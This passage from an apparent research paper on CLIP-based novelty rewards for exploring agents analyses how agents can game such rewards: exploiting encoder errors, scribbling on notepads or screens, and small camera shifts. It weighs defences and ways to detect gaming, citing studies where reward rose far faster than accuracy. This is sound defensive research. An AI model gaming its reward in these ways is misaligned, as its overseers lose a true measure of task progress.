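A novelty reward has one protection that a matching reward lacks, which is that it fades. Suppose an encoder mistakenly gives a wall a matching reward of 0.3. An agent that faces the wall for 600 steps collects 180, and it can do so in every episode. Under network distillation, a view that starts with an error of 0.80 and loses 36% of it on each visit can never pay more than

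$$\frac{0.80}{1 - 0.64} \approx 2.2$$

over the whole of training. FoMoRL's reward fades more slowly, and only within an episode, but a single fixed trick still pays less each time if the count recognises it.

Agents also have less control than image generators over the images they produce. An agent in MiniGrid can only produce pictures made of the game's few symbols, and a robot in a house can only choose where to look and what to move. Neither can produce most of the strange images that might mislead CLIP.

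An encoder error raises a matching reward only if it moves the embedding towards one particular sentence, whereas an error in almost any direction can raise a novelty reward. Suppose an error shifts a view's embedding by 0.3 in a random direction among FoMoRL's 1,024 dimensions. The embedding's similarity to a fixed sentence typically changes by about $0.3/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.009$, while its distance from the unshifted view is 0.3. Real errors are not random in direction, so this example exaggerates the difference, but a novelty reward should still be more sensitive to encoder errors than a matching reward.

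Fading the reward for repeated observations does not help against a source that never repeats, such as a notepad or a screen that the agent controls. The language-model results fit this pattern, because there is always more random text to add. What the environment contains therefore matters more than which CLIP model computes the reward. An agent looks unlikely to gain much by gaming the reward in a plain maze, but quite likely to gain from it in an environment where it can write or change the picture on a screen.

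### Remedies for each route

A threshold can remove the reward for small shifts in the embedding, which an agent can produce by moving its camera slightly. If FoMoRL gave no reward for distances below 0.3, the reward for the slight turn in the corridor would drop from 0.20 to zero, and the reward for the open door would stay at 0.71. A designer could set the threshold by measuring how far apart the embeddings of different views of one room usually are, much as Huang and colleagues set theirs from correct examples. The agent would still get a reward for a new picture on a screen, because it moves the embedding a long way.

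One-time rewards keep an agent from collecting reward for repeated transitions, provided that the system recognises a repeat by its embedding and not by its exact pixels. Similarly, Henaff and colleagues' E3B gives little reward for directions in embedding space that the agent has already covered. Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which a model recommended cities, illustrate why directions work better than distances. Rewarding the average distance between answers led two cities to dominate, because two clusters far apart are enough for a high average. Rewarding the determinant of the similarity matrix, which measures the volume that the answers span, produced the widest range of cities.

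E3B's reward is closely related to that determinant. If $M$ is the matrix built from the earlier embeddings and $e$ is the new one, then

$$\det(M + e e^\top) = \det(M)\,\big(1 + e^\top M^{-1} e\big)$$

and the last term, $e^\top M^{-1} e$, is exactly what E3B pays. An agent that swings between two views is like the model that recommends two cities. FoMoRL's distance keeps paying for the swing, whereas E3B's reward drops quickly because the two directions are already in $M$.

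The system could use several encoders and base the reward on the smallest of their distances, so that an error in one encoder would not be enough to raise the reward. Hong and colleagues' results suggest this would help only partly, because comb. rewards still failed to exclude distorted images. Encoders trained differently should share fewer errors. DINO seems a good partner for CLIP where text causes the errors, since it learns without captions and places images with the same writing close together less often than CLIP does. Suppressing CLIP's text-reading heads is a more direct defence, but the agent would then receive less reward for finding a useful sign or a new line of dialogue.

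Demonstrations also help with misread views, at least for a judge that follows written instructions, which can be tuned. A novelty reward has no instructions, but demonstrations could still help to set its threshold or weight by showing which distances occur during useful behaviour. However, recordings of experts contain few of the tricks an agent might find, such as pressing the camera against a wall or scribbling on a notepad.

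The language-model studies mostly use a different safeguard, tying the novelty reward to success. *ExTra* and *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* give it only for correct answers, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives it only for answers above a quality threshold that depends on the prompt. *CDE* (2025) caps the curiosity reward at a fraction of the task reward. None of these methods transfers easily to a maze with a sparse reward, where an agent that has not yet succeeded would get no reward for exploring.

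Tracking task success alongside the intrinsic reward can reveal gaming by any route, but it does not prevent it. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generation, points out that stopping training early avoids the collapse but leaves its cause in place. A reward curve can mislead when read by itself. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for the format of its answers about charts, and its reward grew 4.7-fold while its accuracy grew 1.1-fold.

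Yao and colleagues also measure how many of the answers that earn more reward after training than before are classified as gaming by a stronger model. If the share is higher than among all answers, this suggests that training is creating the failures, rather than only preserving ones that were already there.

An agent's success rate may stay at zero for a long time even when exploration is going well, so it can't reveal problems early. A simulator can also record measures that the reward does not use, such as the number of rooms entered or doors opened. If the intrinsic reward rises while the agent enters no new rooms, gaming is a likely explanation. If the agent keeps entering new rooms but never completes the task, misdirection is more likely.
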